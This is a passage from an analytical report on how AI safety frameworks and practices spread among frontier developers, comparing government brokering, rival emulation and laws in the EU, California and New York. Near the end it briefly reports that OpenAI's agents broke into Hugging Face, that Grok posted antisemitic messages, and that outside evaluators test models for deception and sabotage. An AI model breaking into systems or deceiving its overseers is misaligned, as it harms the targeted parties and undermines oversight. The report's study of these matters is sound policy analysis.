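Executives explained in the UK government's announcement why their companies signed the Seoul commitments. Most presented the commitments as a continuation of what their company already did. Brad Smith of Microsoft traced its work on responsible AI back to 2016. David Zapolsky of Amazon described "a multi-year effort to establish global norms" and stressed the importance of honouring global commitments. Nick Clegg of Meta pointed to the company's open models and safety tools. Anna Makanju of OpenAI presented its Preparedness Framework as an example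 of the practices the commitments would spread.

None of them said they had signed because a competitor had a framework. This isn't strong evidence against peer emulation, because executives at a government's summit will naturally talk about the government's initiative and about themselves.

OpenAI's later statements show why such explanations need caution. In Seoul, OpenAI described the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* presented the Preparedness Framework as part of its progress on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. But OpenAI had published the framework five months before Seoul, so the Seoul promise can't have caused it. Other companies may also have cited Seoul more because it was convenient in 2025 than because it led them to act.

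### A template from rivals and a deadline from governments

The two accounts are compatible if they explain different things. Anthropic and METR supplied a working example, the UK turned it into general guidance, and the British and South Korean governments turned the guidance into a commitment with a deadline. Anthropic encouraged this, writing after Bletchley in its *Policy recap Q4 2023* that it hoped its policy could guide other developers and serve as a prototype for regulation.

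The two sets of commitments give some support to the idea that governments needed an example first. In July 2023 no major developer had published a safety framework, and the White House commitments did not include a promise to write one. Ten months later three developers had published frameworks, and that promise was the main commitment in the Seoul text. Karnofsky's observation that policymakers find it easier to require what companies already do would explain the change. A simpler possible explanation is that officials became more worried about AI in the meantime and consulted the same experts as the companies.

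Those experts make it harder to separate the influence of rivals from that of governments. METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, looking for signs that the model could copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI therefore had a direct connection to the group that developed the idea of safety frameworks, and did not need to learn of the idea from Anthropic. In Seoul, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, praised the British and South Korean governments for their leadership.

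Rivals had also begun to work together before any of them published a framework. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to identify good safety practices, and the forum later published a guide to what frameworks should contain. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, advised xAI and spoke for it in the Seoul announcement. Staff also moved between companies, starting with Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, made a well-known move to Anthropic in May 2024. His move can't explain OpenAI's framework, because it came after the framework was published and took him away from OpenAI.

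A shared profession could have produced similar frameworks even without much rivalry, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect, but it cannot explain why seven companies published theirs in the same month.

### Which account fits which company

Government brokering best explains why those seven companies published. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had known about Anthropic's policy for well over a year and had already answered a government's questions about such policies, but they published their frameworks only when the deadline they had agreed to arrived. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it had little reason to fear losing customers to Anthropic over a safety framework. Cohere, G42 and xAI were among the first signatories and also published in the month of the deadline. Peer emulation may still have shaped what the seven wrote, and GovAI believes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

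The governments' power was still limited. Eight of the twenty signatories ignored the deadline or responded with something narrower, and neither government could punish them. Peer pressure did not get these companies to comply either. Since all twenty had signed, the signature alone does not explain why the other twelve complied.

Peer emulation fits OpenAI best, because it moved quickly, acknowledged policies like Anthropic's and wrote its framework before any government had obtained a promise to publish one. But the UK had asked about the subject, OpenAI had its own review board, and METR could have supplied the idea directly. Anthropic's policy probably made OpenAI move sooner and more publicly than it would have otherwise, though it is impossible to say how much sooner.

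It takes both rivals and governments to explain Google DeepMind's framework. The company's October 2023 answer shows it was already working on something like Anthropic's scheme, and the Seoul summit gave it an occasion to publish. Without the summit, it might still have published in 2024, though perhaps not in May.

It is unclear whether competitors or governments led Naver and Magic to adopt frameworks. Naver signed the commitments in Seoul and published its framework months before the deadline, earlier than compliance required. But its home government had co-hosted the summit, so Naver may have wanted to please officials as much as to match competitors.

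Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, may be an exception to government brokering. It published its policy in 2024, and a copy of the Seoul text from September 22 of that year still listed only the original 16 signatories, which did not include Magic. Magic may have agreed to the commitments before the UK updated its list. If it had not agreed before publishing, it is the only company besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind known to have published without first promising a government that it would.

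If a company publishes its first framework now, it will be even harder to tell whether rivals or governments prompted the company to do so, because the new laws may require one. OpenAI already keeps a separate framework for Californian and European rules.

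## Regulatory competition and the California effect as models

Once a law requires frameworks, it matters whether strict laws spread from one place to another or lose out to lax ones. In regulatory competition, governments adjust their rules to attract or keep businesses. Two American cases, company law in Delaware and car-emission limits in California, have shaped most of the thinking about it.

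### Delaware and California

An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders wherever the company does business. Most of the biggest American companies have chosen Delaware, which gets a large share of its public revenue from incorporation. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in the Yale Law Journal that Delaware had won this business by favouring managers over shareholders, which forced other states to loosen their own laws or lose companies. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

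Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers can exploit them. Managers who need capital would therefore choose a state that protects shareholders, and competition would improve the law. Scholars still disagree about who was right. Some doubt that there is much of a race, because most companies that don't choose Delaware stay incorporated in their home state.

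California's car rules are the standard example of regulatory competition raising standards. Federal law lets California set its own exhaust limits because the state regulated cars before the federal government did. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to roughly California's level, and California then tightened its own again. Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, named this upward spread the California effect. Carmakers met the strict limits to keep selling in California, and once they had designed a cleaner car they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. Some carmakers even gained from strict limits. German carmakers, which exported heavily to the United States, supported stricter limits in Europe, where their French and Italian rivals lacked the technology.

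The cases differ mainly in what a company gives up to escape a rule. A company can leave a state's corporate law by filing papers and keep all its customers, while a carmaker can escape California's emissions limits only by no longer selling cars there.

A voluntary safety framework resembles Delaware more than California, since a developer chooses its own rules and can sell to anyone. Winter's argument could still apply if customers paid less for a badly protected model, or investors paid less for shares in its developer. But his argument relies on shareholders losing money when managers exploit them, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would be neither customers nor investors.

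### When strict rules spread

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, extended Vogel's idea to the European Union, whose rules on privacy, chemicals and food have changed products sold far outside Europe. She gave five conditions for a jurisdiction to export its rules in this way:

1. Its market is too large for producers to abandon.
2. It has the expertise and the powers to write good rules and enforce them.
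3. It chooses rules stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The rules apply to people or things that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
5. Producers find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions.

The evidence for a California effect in car emission standards is fairly good. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied 129 countries over twenty years and found a race to the top among poor countries as well as rich ones, driven by pressure from importing countries. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, similarly found that developing countries that export more cars and parts to countries with strict limits tend to have stricter limits themselves.

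The effect is harder to find outside cars. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what US states' industries spent on reducing all kinds of pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". A likely reason is that much of this spending goes on factories, and California has no power over pollution from a Michigan factory similar to its power to refuse a dirty car made there.

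Safety frameworks cover both the product and the developer's practices. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is part of the product, as a catalytic converter is part of a car. Security against theft and rules for when to stop training are company practices, so a foreign regulator has to ask about the company as well as the model.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied Bradford's theory to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. It estimated that the EU would make up at least 15 percent of the world's AI market and noted that a few multinational companies dominate the industry. Both conditions make the Act's rules more likely to spread beyond the EU. As a precedent, it cites a finding that 58 percent of popular websites gave American users two of the main rights in the EU's privacy law, the rights to delete their data and to take it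 elsewhere.

They also expected business buyers to be more mobile than consumers, which weakens the fourth condition. A hedge fund might move some of its work abroad to use a better chatbot, but a family won't move for one.

### One model everywhere or regional versions

Siegmann and Anderljung thought some rules on general-purpose models would probably spread, depending on how early in development a company would have to split its product in two. They call a split near the beginning, such as a change to the training data, "early forking". It is expensive because the company then has to build and maintain two models. If other places have no rules of their own, their condition for selling a single version everywhere comes down to this:

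cost of a separate version > sales lost elsewhere because of the safeguard + cost of running the safeguard elsewhere.

Suppose a developer earns 20 in a jurisdiction with strict rules and 80 in the rest of the world. The jurisdiction requires the developer to train its model to refuse requests for help with weapons. The model then also refuses a few harmless requests, which costs the developer 2 in sales elsewhere. Training a second model without the refusals would cost 10, so the developer sells the same model to everyone, and people outside the jurisdiction get the safeguard too.

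Now suppose the jurisdiction requires classifiers that check every request. Using them in the rest of the world would cost the developer 2 to run and another 2 in complaints about blocked requests. Because classifiers are separate from the model, the developer can switch them off by region for 1. Doing so leaves it 3 better off, so it uses the classifiers only where the law requires them.

Anthropic already decides which customers should be exempt from its classifiers, so such a split should be technically manageable. A double standard could still hurt a developer's reputation, as it hurt Nestlé's when critics attacked the food company for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. If the bad press cost the developer more than 3, it would keep the classifiers on everywhere.

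Other safeguards are hard to divide between jurisdictions. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities once, and the result holds wherever it sells the model. Protecting the weights in Europe is pointless if a thief can copy them from a server in Texas.

The size of the market limits how much a jurisdiction can demand. If complying meant delaying the model worldwide, at a cost of 30, the developer would do better to leave the strict jurisdiction and give up 20. Market access can therefore spread tests and security controls much more easily than a pause.

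### What a company has in place of a border

Unlike California, which could keep polluting cars off its roads, Anthropic can't keep a rival's model off the market. The table applies Bradford's conditions to regulators like California and companies like Anthropic.

| Condition | A large jurisdiction | A leading AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Producers need its permission to sell there | Rivals can sell to the developer's customers without asking |
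| Capacity | Officials can inspect and fine | The developer can write a good standard but can't inspect a rival |
| Strictness | It can set stricter rules than others | It can set itself stricter rules than others |
| Immobile targets | Consumers rarely move to avoid a rule | Customers can switch to another model |
| One version everywhere | Depends on the safeguard | Depends on the safeguard |

The leader therefore needs someone else to make access depend on safety, and there are several candidates.

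Business customers can require a supplier to have a framework before they sign a contract. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects the act to affect most businesses in the state indirectly, through the checks they make on vendors. These checks work well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a framework exists, but few purchasing departments could judge whether its thresholds are sensible.

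Cloud platforms come closest to controlling access to the market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other developers' models alongside their own, and all three have published frameworks, so they could refuse to list a model whose developer has none. They have not used this power consistently. In early 2025 Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 from DeepSeek, which has no framework. The platforms make money by offering a wide choice, and a platform that excluded a competitor's model on safety grounds would invite complaints that it was protecting its own. Customers can also download a model like R1 and run it on other machines.

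Public procurement gives governments some of the power over AI developers that California has over carmakers, because a government can refuse to buy from a developer without a framework. But whether this pushes developers toward stricter frameworks depends on the government's priorities. In the US government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses, procurement worked against the stricter developer.

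Insurers could charge less to a developer that follows a good framework, much as they do for buildings with sprinklers. That would help with the losses insurers pay for, but less with the catastrophes that frameworks are mainly about, because a policy has a maximum payout and an insurer gains nothing by preventing damage above it.

Of these, only business customers act mainly on private incentives and have already spread a voluntary standard in other industries.

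### ISO 14001 and Responsible Care

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996. It requires a company to set environmental goals, assign responsibilities and review its progress, but it doesn't limit pollution. An outside auditor checks the company before certifying it. In these respects it resembles an AI safety framework with outside audits.

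In 2006 the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski studied the adoption of ISO 14001 in 108 countries over seven years to see whether trade weakens environmental practice, as people who fear a race to the bottom expect. They found that trade encouraged adoption when a country's main export markets had adopted the standard. A factory owner selling to a country where certificates are common has a reason to get one, even if no law at home requires it.

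Companies could still adopt the standard only on paper. In a separate 2005 study, Prakash and Potoski examined more than 3,000 American plants regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified plants reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers controlled for the plants' earlier records. This result is relevant to safety frameworks because the standard, like most of what they contain, only governs how a company manages itself.

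The chemical industry's experience was worse. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's American trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme. Members had to accept its principles and follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For many years the programme did not require an outside audit, and the association did little to punish members who fell short.

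Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation without doing the work.

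Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later reached a similar result with 3,278 plants at 1,759 firms. Between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the gap equals roughly four years of reductions.

Outside audits are an obvious explanation for the difference between the two programmes, though the programmes also differed in other ways. A foreign buyer could ask a single factory for its ISO certificate, while Responsible Care mostly protected the reputation of the whole industry, which benefited members regardless of their own conduct. Most safety frameworks have been closer to Responsible Care in both respects. Developers judge their own compliance, and an accident at one company could damage the others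 whether or not they had kept their promises.

Neither programme is a perfect guide. Chemical plants had to report their toxic releases to the government, which let researchers compare members with non-members. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much catastrophic risk an AI developer creates.

### The laws that took up frameworks

Governments can add the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. The EU, California and New York have all included safety frameworks in their rules for the most capable models, in somewhat different ways.

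| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who needs a framework | Signatories with a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have revenue above $500 million a year | The same developers as in California |
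| Who sees it | The EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary | Everyone, apart from redactions | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

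#### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet compulsory duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

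The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last asks for a framework, and it applies only to the most advanced models. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Of the twelve developers with published frameworks, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in full. Meta declined to sign, and G42, Magic, Naver and Nvidia do not appear on the list. No large Chinese developer appears on it either. The signatories are therefore mostly developers that had already adopted a framework voluntarily and smaller companies that have no model advanced enough to need one.

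Mistral is the main exception. It ignored the Seoul deadline but signed the whole code, and because its home market is in the EU, it can't easily avoid the rules. If it has a model in the top category, it now has to give the AI Office a framework, although outsiders might never see the full document. The law has probably had an effect on Mistral that neither its rivals' example nor its summit promise had.

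The code also adds its own requirements. A framework must state who in the company is responsible for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes. Companies must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer that meets these demands for Europe has little reason to organise itself differently elsewhere, so this kind of rule should spread.

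Much depends on enforcement. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and how they changed their practices in response.

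The EU can ultimately take a model off the market, the same threat that made California's car rules effective. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

#### California and New York

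The text of New York's law contains the most direct evidence that voluntary frameworks shaped legislation. In the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), legislators found that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that some developers did not provide consistent or sufficient information. They concluded that disclosure should be mandatory. These findings support the norm-setting claim but also show its limits, because legislators thought the norm alone was inadequate.

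New York requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the developer defines its capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within thirty days. It also must not make materially misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. These duties address the unexplained revisions that Zhu found in the voluntary frameworks.

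The developer still sets its own thresholds. New York can punish it for breaking a promise, but the framework rules don't specify how strict the promise must be. A company that already has an ambitious framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend modest promises.

New York's law also shows that copying the first jurisdiction to act can lower a standard. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and agreed with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final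 law does not include the ban. Its language on published frameworks is the same as California's, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York kept some stricter elements, including faster incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations. It also added a rule that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, reproduced by Public.Law). California's car rules also set a condition on market access, but they required the car to pass an emissions test, while New York requires information and a payment from the developer.

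Registration opened in November 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a similar Illinois law will take effect in 2027. The enforcing office is still small. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the hire was announced in September 2026.

State AI laws are also less secure than California's car rules. Congress explicitly allowed California to regulate car exhaust but has not done the same for states regulating AI, and Falcon Rappaport & Berkman describe a growing debate over whether federal law should override the state laws.

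#### Have the laws changed what developers publish?

Laws have clearly spread from one legislature to another, but there is less evidence that they have affected developers that had no framework. The 19 months without a new adopter include the start of the EU's duties and the first nine months of California's law. This is an early result, because New York's law had not yet taken effect and a European framework can stay private.

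Companies that already had frameworks can keep legal requirements separate from their voluntary commitments, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their compliance documents. Writing a second framework costs very little, unlike training a second model, so a strict law need not lead a company to strengthen its voluntary promises to match. The legal document might even become the one that matters, leaving the company free to weaken its voluntary framework.

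A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would go beyond disclosure by requiring independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and it could also limit the computing power developers use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Audits would bring safety frameworks closer to ISO 14001 than to Responsible Care. A limit on computing power would be much harder to spread, because a developer could move its training to another state and keep selling the model in New York unless the law also covered models trained elsewhere.

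## Cases in which a rival matched a specific practice

Individual practices are easier to trace from one company to another than whole frameworks. One developer adopts a practice on a known date, a competitor adopts it later, and the record sometimes indicates why.

Two companies can also do the same thing without either following the other. Two shops that put umbrellas in the window on the same wet morning are both responding to the rain. A true case of matching should therefore meet four conditions:

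- The leader adopted the practice first.
- The follower knew about it before adopting it.
- No shared cause, such as a law, a common threat or the same evidence, explains both decisions.
- The follower kept the practice up.

Frontier developers build similar models at about the same time, so their decisions to adopt a practice nearly always have some causes in common. But a shared cause may explain why both companies acted without explaining why they chose the same measure.

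### System cards

OpenAI published system cards before Anthropic did, for its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card covered the harmful answers that early versions gave and the tests that METR's predecessor ran. Anthropic published a similar report with Claude 2 in July 2023. It called such reports model cards until February 2025, when it switched to OpenAI's term.

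Anthropic certainly knew about the GPT-4 card, but it might well have written its own without OpenAI's example. Both companies drew on model cards, which Google researchers had proposed in 2019 and which OpenAI published for GPT-2 and GPT-3 while Anthropic's founders still worked there. Ten days after Claude 2 came out, both companies promised the White House that they would report publicly on the abilities and limits of their major new models.

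The case of xAI is clearer. Although it had promised in Seoul to report on its models' abilities and limits, it released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a system card. Safety researchers at rival companies objected within days. Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised the omission, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch the model without documenting any safety tests. xAI published a model card on August 20 and more cards with later models that autumn. The rivals' criticism probably helped bring this about, but xAI also had to repair its image after Grok posted antisemitic messages the day before the launch.

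Companies that regularly published model cards have also delayed or skipped them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, so a company that keeps publishing cards may simply be obeying the law.

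OpenAI also led in letting outsiders test models before release. It dates its support for independent tests of early model versions to the launch of GPT-4. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers and said it reported their findings in system cards where possible. Outside testing has continued, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage. Safety practices have therefore not always spread from Anthropic to OpenAI.

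### Classifiers that block help with biological weapons

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers against weapons-related requests, in May 2025. OpenAI announced strong biological safeguards of its own two months later. A fuller list of dates weakens the impression that OpenAI was catching up.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 3 | Anthropic publishes research on classifiers that block attempts to get around a model's protections |
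| April 16 | OpenAI releases its o3 and o4-mini models with a monitor for biological and chemical threats |
| May 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 17 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and adds further safeguards |
| August 20 | xAI discloses filters for biological and chemical weapons in its Grok 4 card |

Anthropic published the research first, but OpenAI had a biological monitor in a released product a month before Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic's February paper could still have influenced its rivals by showing that the method worked and roughly what it would cost. In its tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They raised computing costs by about 24 percent and increased refusals of ordinary requests only slightly.

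OpenAI built a different system for ChatGPT agent, in which a fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology and a second model then reasons about whether the answer would be dangerous.

OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons in common for adding safeguards. In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, published a test of practical virology questions on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it, so both companies had similar evidence about similar models. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it added the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had reasoned similarly, adding its own because it could not rule out the danger.

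Each company's own framework also called for safeguards at that point. A defender of the race-to-the-top argument could argue that Anthropic's influence worked through the frameworks. If Anthropic's policy led OpenAI to publish its framework sooner in 2023, it may also have made OpenAI more prepared to act in 2025. This is plausible, but it would mean that Anthropic helped create the conditions for OpenAI to use classifiers, which is a weaker claim than that OpenAI copied them from Anthropic.

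OpenAI has kept the practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists blocking safeguards among the company's protections, along with alignment training, isolated test environments and monitoring.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published their results on August 27. OpenAI's announcement, which Longterm Wiki has archived, described a pilot and a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation".

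Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in long simulated conversations involving high-stakes situations, such as a user asking for help with a crime. It found that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated wrongdoers. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that a single team cannot think of every useful scenario and that developers would find more problems if they shared their findings.

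OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer when they were unsure, on up to 70 percent of the questions in one test. Its own reasoning models answered more of the questions but also got more of them wrong.

The race-to-the-top argument depends on outside comparison of developers, and rivals publishing each other's faults is about as close as developers have come to that. The companies were still commercial rivals. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said OpenAI could still use the models for safety tests.

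The two companies agreed on the exercise and carried it out together, so neither was matching the other's lead. It is also uncertain whether the practice lasted. An outside group, METR, ran a broader comparison in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR designed that exercise to be repeated, and a company may find it easier to show secrets to METR than to a competitor.

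### An OpenAI researcher criticises Anthropic's tests

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, largely from a survey of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, the point at which a model could do much of the work of building its successors. Noam Brown publicly objected that the survey was a weak basis for the decision.

Anthropic's evidence on this subject has since become stronger. In May, METR (2026) published an outside review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly. Anthropic's August report included scores on a test of how well its models could substitute for its researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased internal model scored 62.8 percent, up from 54.8 percent for an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

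The sequence is consistent with Brown's criticism having pushed Anthropic to do better, but it doesn't establish that he was the cause. Outside review had begun months before he spoke up, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in October 2025 using internal documents and interviews with key employees. The models were also improving quickly, so Anthropic would have needed better tests even without the criticism. Brown may have added some pressure to a change that was already under way.

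### Outside evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. The gap between leader and follower is the shortest of any case, and the two companies' actions through early December can be compared.

#### Before the promises

Anthropic gave outside safety researchers employee-level access to its models as early as 2024, for particular research projects. METR staff started working at the company on August 12, 2026, a month before Amodei's essay, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic was therefore ahead in practice as well as in announcing the idea.

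Both companies were also under pressure. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face. In the week of the promises, politicians were discussing urgent regulation, and Coxon's resignation set off what *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) called a media storm.

Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine both its training methods and its finished products. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He also asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers, so he was not counting on competition alone.

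#### Why Altman followed

The shared pressure explains why OpenAI needed to announce something, but not why Altman chose the same measure as Anthropic, in nearly the same words, on the same day. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's, which is hard to doubt.

Amodei usually credits recruits with putting pressure on other companies, but the response came within a day, too quickly for recruits to have caused it. Altman was more likely thinking of the press, politicians and his own staff. In an interview published the same day, he said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

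#### What Anthropic delivered

Within a week, Anthropic announced its first new partner, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is a less detached judge than METR.

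On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive.

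METR published the first results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR took no payment and held about fifteen interviews with staff.

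METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

#### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16, two months after Altman's promise, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight.

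The other two partners published their terms, which allow a comparison with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Eleven weeks for the first assessment, with a promise of ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
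| Talking to staff | About fifteen interviews | Freely with approved employees; OpenAI must be told before others have a substantive talk | Not stated in the published terms |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | One report, on released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-like access. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. However, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that the group may publicly explain its conditions and limits.

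Outside researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four partners seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

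#### A matched promise and a narrower practice

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's promise. Six American companies signed this joint commitment on September 29, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary.

The accord came seventeen days after the two promises, so it can't have caused them. But it could have caused the November programme, and a company that wanted to do less than it had promised could conveniently use the accord as a replacement. The evaluators had also been campaigning for access. On the day of the signing, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack,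 which arose much earlier in development.

Still, OpenAI would probably have offered less without Anthropic's example. OpenAI's partners are now working on site with unreleased material, which Mowshowitz welcomed, though he complained about the terms. Altman matched Anthropic's promise immediately, but his company has so far matched only part of the practice, and most of its pilots have barely begun.

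### Safety cases before training

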